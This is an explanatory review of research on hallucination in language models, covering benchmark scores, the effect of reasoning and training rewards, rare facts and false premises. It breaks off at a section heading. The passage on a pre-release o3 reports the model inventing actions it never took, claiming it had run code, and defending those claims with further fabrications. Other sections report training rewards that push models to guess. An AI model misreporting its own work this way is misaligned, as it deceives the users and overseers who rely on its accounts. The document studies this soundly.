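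Removing easy questions affects some measures more than others. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. If the testers then drop 30 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and its wrong-answer share rises from 20% to 29%, although its answers to the remaining questions are the same. Its AA hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that measure ignores the questions a model answers correctly. The AA rate would still change if the model were more or less inclined to guess on any new questions.

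The results on the new version are nevertheless much better than those of a year earlier. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, or roughly one wrong answer for every six or seven right ones. Claude Opus 4.1, the leader in November 2025, gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

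Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on the old version in September, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. Fable 5.2's share of wrong answers on the new version is about half that, but the comparison is inexact because the questions changed. Most models have lower net scores on the new version, so the change of test is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Fable 5.2 still guesses fairly often when it lacks the right answer. It failed to answer 21% of the questions fully correctly and gave a wrong answer to about 12%, so its AA hallucination rate is about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of only 4%, so they gave wrong answers to at most 4% of the test, however many questions they failed to answer correctly.

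The Gemini models achieve this partly by answering fewer questions. Settings of Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. A model with a 4% AA rate and a net score no higher than 64 has an accuracy of at most about 66%. Each Gemini model therefore gave at least 13 fewer right answers per hundred questions than Fable 5.2, and at least eight fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.2 is the better choice for someone who will check the answers, but someone who can't may prefer one of the Gemini models.

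### Very small models

A low AA hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%. Another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%.

Google's Gemma 3 270M, a model small enough to run on a phone, is an extreme example. It answered fewer than 1% of the questions correctly in the March results. Its AA hallucination rate was 32%, lower than any OpenAI model's in the table above, because it gave no answer or only a partly correct one to about two-thirds of the questions. When it attempted a full answer, it was wrong about 97% of the time.

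Small models don't always abstain, either. Gemma 3 4B, a larger model in the same family, answered 8% of the questions correctly and 91% wrongly, and its AA rate of 99% was the highest of all. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. A model's ability to answer questions and its tendency to abstain seem to depend on different parts of its development.

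### SimpleQA and the effect of instructions

SimpleQA Verified, the revised test by Haas and colleagues, is a useful check because Google researchers made it and it covers some of the same models. GPT-5's F-score there was more than 17 points higher than GPT-4o's. Applying the same formula to the AA-Omniscience results, with partly correct answers counted as abstentions, gives GPT-5 an F-score of 43% and GPT-4o 26% or 28%, depending on its version, so GPT-5 leads by 15 to 17 points. The two organisations used different questions and graders but measured nearly the same improvement.

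The tests disagree, however, on whether false answers became less common. In OpenAI's run of the original SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 40% with GPT-5's reasoning model. On AA-Omniscience, it rose from 30% or 45% to 49%.

The difference in instructions probably explains much of this. GPT-4o abstained on only 4% of the SimpleQA questions. On AA-Omniscience, where the prompt encourages abstention, it left between 31% and 50% of the questions without a full answer. GPT-5's figures were 5% on SimpleQA and 11% on AA-Omniscience. GPT-4o's behaviour changed much more between the two tests, so it did better on the one that encouraged abstention. The questions also differ, which may account for part of the gap.

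Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement may also depend on instructions. When Epoch AI ran SimpleQA Verified with a prompt that contained only the question, the model declined to answer 2% of the time. On AA-Omniscience, it abstained or gave a partly correct answer 22% of the time. People rarely tell a chatbot that they prefer no answer to a wrong one, so many users may see less improvement than the model's AA-Omniscience score suggests.

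## Does longer reasoning reduce hallucination or increase it?

Longer reasoning can reduce hallucination or increase it. Most of the evidence from 2025 shows reasoning models giving more false answers than the models they replaced or were built from, especially to questions that have no answer. Tests of newer models are more mixed. The effect depends mainly on what developers rewarded in training, the kind of question, and the length of the answer.

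### The reversal of April 2025

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it published their results on PersonQA, its set of questions about people. Both models hallucinated far more than o1 did. The first two columns of figures are OpenAI's, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Abstentions | Error rate on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
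| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The calculated columns assume that OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions. OpenAI described PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but in that case o1's accuracy and hallucination rate should add up to 100%, and they add up to 63%.

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones. This fits the results, in which o3 attempted 29 more questions out of every 100 than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 had attempted that many questions with o1's error rate of 25% on attempted questions, it would have been wrong on about 23% of the test instead of 33%. On this calculation, fewer abstentions explain about 7 points of the 17-point rise, and a higher error rate on attempts explains the other 10.

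That split probably understates the effect of abstaining less. The questions o1 declined were presumably harder than the ones it answered, so any model would have had a higher error rate on them. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 attempted, it got 17 of the 29 extra ones wrong, or 59%. o3's additional errors may therefore have come from guessing more often on questions where guesses were usually wrong, and not from having less knowledge than o1. Only results for individual questions could settle this, and OpenAI said that the cause needed more research.

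The same explanation doesn't work for o4-mini, which gave 11 fewer right answers and 32 more wrong answers than o1 per hundred questions. OpenAI attributed this to the model's size, since smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more.

On SimpleQA, the gap between the two larger models was narrower. o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong, and o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong. o3 apparently attempted every question, while o1 abstained on about 9%.

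These results show that a newer reasoning model can give more correct answers than an older one and also twice as many false ones. They can't show that reasoning itself causes hallucination, because all three models reason before they answer.

### Actions that o3 had not taken

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that an early version of o3 often hallucinated about how it had answered a question, describing steps it had never taken (*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, 2025). Asked for a large prime number, for example, it said that it had generated and checked one with Python code, although it could not run code in the conversation. When users challenged such claims, o3 often defended them with further inventions, in one case saying that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

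These errors do not involve obscure knowledge. Some of the causes Transluce suggested apply to any language model, such as a tendency to go along with what the user seems to assume. Others are more specific to reasoning models. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not reward a model for admitting that it can't do something. A model that learned to solve problems with a code tool may also describe using the tool when it is unavailable.

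The last possible cause is that OpenAI's reasoning models did not keep their chain of thought between turns of a conversation. A user who asked o3 how it had reached its previous answer was therefore asking about text that was no longer available to the model. It could say so or make up a plausible account. Transluce offered these causes as hypotheses, which it could not test without access to o3's training.

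### Questions that should not get a definite answer

The largest study of abstention in reasoning models is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 20 datasets for more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have a false premise or no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also made unanswerable maths and science questions by deleting the background information from standard test problems.

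One study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, to isolate the effect of reasoning. One was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and the other was s1.1, built from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions they should have declined to answer, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often on average. The decline extended to maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. In those subjects, s1.1 became more accurate on answerable questions but worse at recognising unanswerable ones, and it often invented the missing information.

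Kirichenko and colleagues then varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). Longer reasoning raised accuracy, but abstention did not improve on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. The Llama-based model showed the same trend, but results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports signs inside reasoning models that they had identified a problem as unsolvable, even when they went on to answer it. This suggests that part of the fault lies in the step from the reasoning to the answer, which a developer could in principle correct without teaching the model anything new.

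The 24% figure is not a rise in the hallucination rate, because some of the questions are matters of opinion, and a definite answer to one of those is overconfident without being false. The grader, a small Llama model, matched human judgement only 88% of the time. Both reasoning models had learned by imitating written-out reasoning, whereas OpenAI trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

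Kirichenko and colleagues looked at reinforcement learning separately, using Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. Abstention improved on most kinds of question as the model was trained on example answers and then on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded correct answers to maths problems and other tasks that a program can check.

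### What the training rewards

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested that last stage directly. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earned 0. On a solvable problem, a guess with any chance of being right therefore had a higher expected reward than abstaining.

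All four models became less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it. In an example from the paper, someone erases one number from a row of consecutive whole numbers, and the problem gives the average of the rest. The original version says the row starts at 1. Without that detail, the problem has no single answer, but the trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

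Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, the same Qwen model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Although the training used only maths problems, the model also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% with standard training. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on primary-school maths and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems. The smallest of the four models hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

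This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, because the models still wrote out their reasoning and only the training problems and their rewards had changed. But the 99% figure may overstate how well the method works. All the answerable questions in the evaluation were maths, so a model that had also started to decline ordinary factual questions would have scored just as well.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also suggests that rewarding only the final answer may contribute to hallucination. It reports much higher hallucination rates on three tests after training with reinforcement learning or long examples of reasoning. In a manual check of 200 errors, most came from incorrect steps in the reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't discourage incorrect steps that happen to lead to a correct answer.

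### Short facts and long answers

Reasoning can help on short factual questions. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier quiz. All four models trained on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning were more accurate than their counterparts on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points.

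Models that had only one of the two kinds of training mostly got worse. The largest drop was in a model trained by reinforcement alone, whose TriviaQA accuracy fell from 45% to 16%. Yao and colleagues found that models with only one kind of training tended to repeat a flawed line of thought in different words, and that those trained by reinforcement alone sometimes gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning. These failures matter less for commercial products, since companies generally use both kinds of training for their main models, but they cast doubt on imitation-trained models as substitutes for commercial models in research. The Llama-based model in Kirichenko and colleagues' study was imitation-trained, and its SimpleQA accuracy was five points lower than the ordinary Llama model's.

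Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, which never penalises a guess, and o3 beat o1 on accuracy too.

Long answers give a different picture. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested two reasoning models on six sets of prompts that call for detailed answers, including biographies and LongFact. An automatic grader similar to SAFE checked the claims in each answer. DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 appear in both studies, so the effect of answer length is visible in a single pair:

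| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA, correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |
| Long answers, supported claims | 55.0% | 44.7% |

R1 answered slightly more short factual questions correctly than V3, but its long answers contained more unsupported claims. OpenAI's explanation for o3 doesn't fit here, because R1 gave fewer supported claims per answer than V3 (27 versus 31). It fits Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ better. QwQ gave more supported claims than its counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B (27 versus 22), but a smaller share of its claims were supported (38% versus 51%).

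One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can use all its reasoning on a short question to recall and check one fact. A biography may contain 50 facts, and training on maths and code gives a model little practice in checking each of them. Chen and colleagues also point to this gap in training, and they tried to fix it by rewarding factual long answers.

The researchers first found that models could earn the reward without giving better answers. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The reward they settled on for an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* were supported, was *F* / (*T* + 1), plus 0.1 if a language model preferred the answer to the original model's.

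With this reward, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before answering. The share of its claims that were supported rose from 45% to 68%. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer and unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.8, so the model did not improve by writing less. When they left out the preference for better answers, the supported share was slightly higher, at 70%, but a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the original model's answers more than half the time.

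Training can clearly make a reasoning model more factual, but it is less clear whether the reasoning contributed, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a non-reasoning model with the same reward. They also used two implementations of the same checking method, one for the reward and one for the final scores, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

### Tests of newer models

Researchers have since made a cleaner comparison by testing models that can either reason first or answer directly. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and two Claude models on questions about artificial settings for which a program has every correct answer: small grid-based game worlds, chess positions, and records of an AI agent's work in a computer terminal. The paper uses a broad definition of hallucination that covers any false statement about the setting, so it includes many chess errors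 that would count elsewhere as faulty reasoning.

| Setting | Model | Wrong without reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Chess | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% | 19.8% |
| Chess | Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 24.7% |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 5.1% |
| Terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (maximum setting) | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Grid worlds | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% | 7.7% |
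| Grid worlds | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 6.4% |

Reasoning greatly improved results in chess, where a model can work out the answer from the given position. Part of that gain may come from the test set-up, since models without reasoning generally had only 256 tokens for their answer, while reasoning models had an additional 16,000 or so for reasoning.

In the grid worlds, reasoning made the Claude models better at reading the current state of the grid but worse at predicting what would happen next, such as how a fire or flood would spread. Opus's error rate on those predictions rose from 20.1% to 25.2%, and Sonnet's from 19.7% to 24.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events.

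Even with reasoning on, GPT-5.5 still did worst on terminal questions that could not be answered from the record, where the correct response was to say so. It got 23% of these wrong, compared with less than 3% in every other category of terminal question. At three of its four reasoning settings it did worse on them than with no reasoning, although the high setting gave the best result. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports a related pattern in Qwen3 models that had to spot hallucinations in other text. Reasoning helped them catch more hallucinations but made them less likely to reply that they were uncertain.

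Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, found that one model hallucinated less when it reasoned more. They asked models about terms and events that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination. When asked where a made-up term came from, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated 73% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 44% at medium. Its rates also fell for every other question type they report. One explanation they consider is that extra reasoning helps a model search its stored knowledge, which could also help it detect that the search found nothing.

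These rates exclude unfinished responses, and at the medium setting the model often reached its length limit while still reasoning. If this happened more often with terms it would otherwise have made something up about, the improvement is smaller than it looks. Jung and Gonen also found higher rates in reasoning models than in most of the ordinary models they tested, but they did not compare each reasoning model with the model it was built from, so the difference could have other causes.

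The best evidence that reasoning reduces hallucination in ordinary use comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 on ChatGPT-style prompts with search. The reasoning model made false claims less than half as often as the fast model, but they are separate models, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

Increasing the reasoning effort of a single model has less certain benefits. In Artificial Analysis's tests of expert knowledge without search, GPT-5.2 gave about six more right answers per hundred questions at its extra-high reasoning setting than at medium, but also about seven more wrong ones. The difference between o1 and o3 was similar, with o3 giving more right answers and more wrong ones. Fan and colleagues also did not find that more reasoning effort steadily reduced hallucination in long answers with citations.

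## Which short questions still draw false answers?

A question with a one-word answer can be hard because few texts contain the answer, because it takes several steps to find, or because no correct answer exists. Newer models have improved most on questions that take several steps. They have improved less consistently on rare facts, and there is least evidence of improvement on questions with a false premise or no answer.

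### Rare facts

During pretraining, a model adjusts its internal weights slightly with each passage it processes. If thousands of pages name the capital of France, those adjustments add up. A fact that appears on only one or two pages may leave almost no trace. The model will still have learned from millions of similar sentences what kind of answer fits, such as a plausible year or a surname common in the region. It can therefore produce a convincing guess about a fact it never learned. (Kalai and colleagues give a formal version of this argument for facts that appear only once.)

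*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured the effect with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from the database Wikidata. Each question asks for one fact about one subject, such as the director of a film or a person's occupation. The paper used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often people write about it. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

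Larger models did much better than smaller ones on popular subjects but hardly any better on obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions about obscure subjects, an open model with 6 billion weights got 15% right and one with 20 billion got 16%. *When Not to Trust Language Models* concluded that larger models reliably memorize facts about less popular subjects, but still not most rare facts.

Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. A model can often infer a country from the sound of a name, and it can answer "red" whenever a question asks for a colour. PopQA also counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether a model that lacked a fact made one up or declined to answer.

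*Head-to-Tail* (2023) counted wrong answers separately from abstentions. GPT-4's accuracy and its share of wrong answers both fell as the subjects became more obscure, so it must have abstained more often. Meta's Llama 2 70B gave more wrong answers on more obscure subjects.

GPT-4 also gave more false answers about the rarest types of fact. *Head-to-Tail* sorted its questions by how common the type of fact was in a database. GPT-4 got 43% right and 20% wrong on the more common types, and 37% right and 26% wrong on the rarest. The gap is fairly small, perhaps because databases tend to record unusual details mainly about famous subjects.

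Bang and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-4o in *HalluLens*. They ranked Wikipedia pages by how central each one is in the site's network of links, divided them into ten groups by rank, and generated 5,000 short questions, with equal numbers from each group. GPT-4o got 53% right and 43% wrong, and abstained on only 4%. When it did answer, it was wrong more often on questions from less central pages.

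By contrast, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, got 32% right and about 12% wrong, and abstained on 57%. Its error rate on the questions it attempted stayed roughly level from the easiest group to the hardest, because it declined more of the obscure ones. A model can therefore avoid giving a false answer about a rare fact if it can detect that it lacks the fact. The drawback was that Llama left more than half the questions unanswered, even though Wikipedia contains every answer and the model had very likely trained on it.

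An update to a smaller Llama model had the opposite effect. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 20% of the questions, compared with 52% for Llama 3.1 70B. The newer model answered 40% correctly, up from 30%, but its share of wrong answers rose from about 18% to 40%.

Models vary widely in how well they judge which subjects are obscure. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, asked 22 models to rate their own knowledge of 3,884 real bacterial species. They compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each name, which ranged from 118 million for *Escherichia coli* to four for *Qipengyuania xiamenensis*. GPT-4's ratings followed the search counts fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The correlation was 0.36 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller and later model. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as extensive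 for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4.

The best evidence on how the newest models handle obscure facts comes from SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience. Accuracy on the original AA-Omniscience more than doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, which makes the 2022 forecast look too pessimistic. However, a fact that only experts know isn't necessarily rare in training text.

False answers did not decline at the same pace. Among OpenAI's models, only GPT-6 Astra had a clearly smaller share of wrong answers than both GPT-4o versions. Neither SimpleQA nor AA-Omniscience sorts its questions by rarity, so these results don't show whether models' performance on rare facts is catching up with their performance on common ones.

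### Questions that need several steps

To answer "In what year was the director of *Alien* born?", a model has to identify Ridley Scott and then retrieve his birth year, 1937. A model that can produce each fact separately may still get the year wrong. Few texts mention the film and the birth year together, so a model that answers immediately has to connect the two facts internally. If it writes the director's name first, it then only has to produce a famous person's birth year.

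Errors also accumulate across steps. If a model is right 90% of the time on each of two steps, and the errors are independent, it will get both right 81% of the time.

An early mistake can also lead a model to make false claims that it would otherwise reject. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

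- **Prime numbers:** whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime.
- **Senators:** whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college.
- **Flights:** whether a list of 12 one-way flights contains a route between two cities.

GPT-4 began its answers with "yes" or "no" about 96% of the time, before giving any explanation. When asked whether New Hampshire had ever had a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, it said yes and named John P. Hale. In a separate conversation, it said Hale had gone to Bowdoin College.

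The table shows the share of questions each model answered wrongly. For the last column, the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 68% | 75% | 7% |
| Senators | 31% | 87% | 0% |
| Flights | 82% | 88% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues extracted the false claims that the models gave to support their wrong answers and asked about each one in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and GPT-3.5 rejected 67%. GPT-4 therefore produced most of its false explanations to support an answer it had already given, not because it lacked the knowledge.

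Both results are harder to interpret because the right answer never changes within a set of test questions. Every number is prime, and none of the senators or routes exists. GPT-4's error rates are far above the 50% that random guessing would produce, which suggests that it tended to give the same answer each time. GPT-3.5 may have done better partly because this tendency was weaker.

A tendency to answer "no" could also explain some of GPT-4's apparent self-correction on prime numbers, where "no" was its usual wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the follow-up. The senator questions are better evidence of self-correction because GPT-4 had to change its answer from "yes" to "no". It rejected 74% of its false claims on those questions and, in Hale's case, named the correct college.

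When GPT-4 wrote out the steps before answering, its average error rate fell from 83% to 4%, but early mistakes still led to later ones. In 55 of the 58 answers that were still wrong, GPT-4 made a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the invented one to continue the route.

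Reasoning models write out their steps by default, so they should rarely commit to an answer too early. But Zhang and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results can't show how often a reasoning model builds on an early mistake in its chain of thought.

In *HalluWorld*, a more recent comparison, Liu and colleagues controlled how much of each environment a model could see, sometimes hiding parts of it. Answering correctly depends much less on rare knowledge than on combining the available facts and recognising when some are missing. The next table gives the share of wrong answers from GPT-4o and from GPT-5.5 at its medium reasoning setting, on the grid worlds and the terminal records.

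| What the question requires | Grid, GPT-4o | Grid, GPT-5.5 | Terminal, GPT-4o | Terminal, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a current value | 10.0% | 0.4% | 35.2% | 0.9% |
| Tracking earlier observations | 17.2% | 5.9% | 34.3% | 2.8% |
| Combining several places or records | 11.3% | 2.7% | 39.6% | 1.9% |
| Working out causes and effects | 29.0% | 25.3% | 35.9% | 0.9% |
| Recognising that there is not enough information | 0.5% | 0.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |

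In chess, the error rate fell from 62.9% for GPT-4o to 0.3% for GPT-5.5. The comparison favours the newer model, however, because GPT-4o had to keep to the short answer limit for models without reasoning and couldn't write out a long calculation. GPT-5.4 wrote the terminal questions, so they may also favour other models in its family.

With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.5 still gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o on the terminal questions (13.6% against 38.4%), but it lost most of its advantage in chess. Of two smaller models without reasoning, the newer GPT-5.4 mini did only slightly better than GPT-4o mini on the terminal questions (50.3% wrong against 51.8%).

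Models have barely improved since GPT-4o at predicting what will happen next in a grid world. In one level, a model has to work out which tiles will still be passable at a later step of a flood. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on this level, while o3 was wrong 43% of the time. In another level, objects drift down a river, and models tended to repeat the positions on an outdated notice instead of calculating the new ones.

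Accurate notices could also increase errors. Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 42% of the time on one level when a notice correctly described the rules, and 28% of the time without the notice. Liu and colleagues suggest that even accurate written rules can disrupt a model's reasoning about cause and effect.

### False premises, invented names and questions with no answer

Some questions are worded as if they had a correct answer, but there is none to recall or calculate. An invented name made from familiar parts can also look just like a real name that the model has rarely seen.

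Bang and colleagues created names for things that don't exist in two ways. They mixed words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produced names such as "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal. They also used language models to generate fictional businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and ran web searches to check that none existed. They then asked models for information about each one.

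| Model | Mixed scientific and medical names | Invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% |

The figures show how often each model treated the invented thing as real. GPT-4o did so for two-thirds of the mixed names. Llama 3.1 405B had by far the lowest rates of these models, which fits its general tendency to decline questions, including more than half of the answerable Wikipedia ones. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Llama 3.1 70B on both kinds of name.

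The grading was strict about hedged answers. One Claude model described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then added that this was about all it could confidently say. The answer reasonably counted as a failure, because it falsely claimed that the plant existed and was native to Mexico.

Münch and colleagues tested a similar ability on 57 models, including several from the GPT-5 family. They made up 200 bacterial names, from the obviously odd "Amber Field" to the more convincing "Mycobacterium ferrum", which combines a real genus with an invented species. They asked each model to rate how much it knew about each species and told it to answer "NA" if the name wasn't real.

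GPT-5 rated its knowledge of only 2.5% of the invented names, and the small GPT-5 nano did so for 0.5%. But Münch and colleagues report that large older models such as GPT-4 did so for no more than 1.5%, so GPT-5 had no room to improve meaningfully. The worst model, Llama 3.2 3B, rated its knowledge of 92% of the names.

The prompt probably explains much of the contrast with GPT-4o's 66% on mixed names, although the two studies also used different models and names. Bang and colleagues asked for information as an ordinary user would, while Münch and colleagues' prompt stated that a name might not be real and provided an answer for that case. A low error rate on invented names can also result from declining to answer too often. GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano answered "NA" for about twice as many *real* species as other models did.

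In medicine, a false premise may be one detail in an otherwise plausible case. Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test, and gave them to several leading models. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the models routinely accepted the invented detail and often elaborated on it, explaining conditions and treatments that don't exist.

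The researchers then repeated the test with a line added to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate, which cut the errors nearly in half. This warning is most useful to developers, who can add it to every prompt, because a doctor who has mistyped a drug name has no reason to include it. Mount Sinai reports the reduction for the models as a group, so the result doesn't show whether newer models did better.

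In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) compared five models of different ages by asking them 100 questions about orthodontics in May and June 2026. The models included the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a year later. Forty-five of the questions referred to something that does not exist. Some of these listed a made-up bracket system among real ones.

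About 90% of the 500 answers contained a hallucination by the study's broadest definition, mostly because they cited references that the researchers could not verify. Only 13% contained one that could change a patient's treatment, such as a detailed description of a treatment protocol that doesn't exist. The five models' rates on this narrower measure ranged from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly.

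Claude Opus 4.5 showed no clear advantage over GPT-4o on the dangerous errors, which matter most, although a test with 100 questions can easily miss a modest difference. These errors clustered heavily on the same questions, which suggests that most models accept certain inventions as real. The automatic rules for spotting an invented protocol excluded any answer with a hedging phrase, so a model could lower its rate by sounding less certain.

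Some questions are unanswerable because the necessary information is missing. In *HalluWorld*'s terminal records, GPT-5.5 still gave a definite answer to almost a quarter of these questions, about half GPT-4o's rate. It improved more on every other type of terminal question, making more than 90% fewer errors than GPT-4o. The slower progress on unanswerable questions fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain.

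### All three difficulties in one test

The tests of rare facts, multi-step questions and false premises mostly used different models and graders, so progress on them is hard to compare. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) includes all three difficulties in one set of 827 Arabic questions. Alansari and Luqman tested 17 models without search, and people judged the answers.

Questions with false premises and questions with deliberately confusing wording misled every model in the test. One question asks when Saudi Arabia, which was never a colony, gained independence from colonial rule. Another asks whether a Muslim may fast on the 10th of Muharram if it falls on Eid, although the two can't coincide in the Islamic calendar. Some models ignored the contradiction and said whether the fast was allowed.

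The table gives the share of answers that contained a factual hallucination. The categories overlap, so a history question may also require several steps.

| Questions | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 46% | 80% | 25% |
| Require reasoning | 43% | 36% | 78% | 21% |
| History before 1999 | 42% | 53% | 83% | 29% |
| Arab culture | 47% | 60% | 86% | 33% |
| Worded to mislead | 45% | 51% | 82% | 31% |

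GPT-5 hallucinated less than GPT-4o in every category. Its rate was about half GPT-4o's on questions that require reasoning and roughly 30% lower on the others. o4-mini did better than GPT-4o only on the reasoning questions.

o3's results are surprisingly bad, especially next to those of the smaller o4-mini. Its answers averaged only five words, and the graders did not count cautious answers as hallucinations, so it may have lost out by leaving no room for doubt. That is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since GPT-5's answers averaged only eight words.

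These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. Alansari and Luqman kept 327 of the questions because at least three of the 17 models had hallucinated on them, and wrote the other 500 to target similar weaknesses. The categories are also approximate. Many facts about Arab history and culture are well known, and some of the misleading questions are about stereotypes or ask the model whether it is human.

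*HalluScore* and *HalluWorld* both report that models have improved most on multi-step questions, at least when they have time to reason. The next largest improvement is on rare facts, because newer models can recall many more of them. Until GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI's models still often guessed when they lacked the answer.

Questions with no correct answer seem to have improved the least, although the evidence is thin. GPT-5.5's results on unanswerable terminal questions and GPT-5's on misleading Arabic ones both suggest this. For invented names, the only direct comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is the bacteria test, on which GPT-4 was already nearly perfect. *HalluLens* tests no GPT model newer than GPT-4o, and Mount Sinai's account of the planted medical details doesn't report results for older and newer models separately.

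## How reliable are long answers with citations in law, medicine, research and code?

With web search, leading models answer nearly all short factual questions correctly. Search helps much less when a model has to write a long answer and cite a source for each claim. Fan and colleagues tested such answers in four fields. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, averaged a hallucination rate of about 30%. Without search, every model tested averaged above 50%.

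### How the test works

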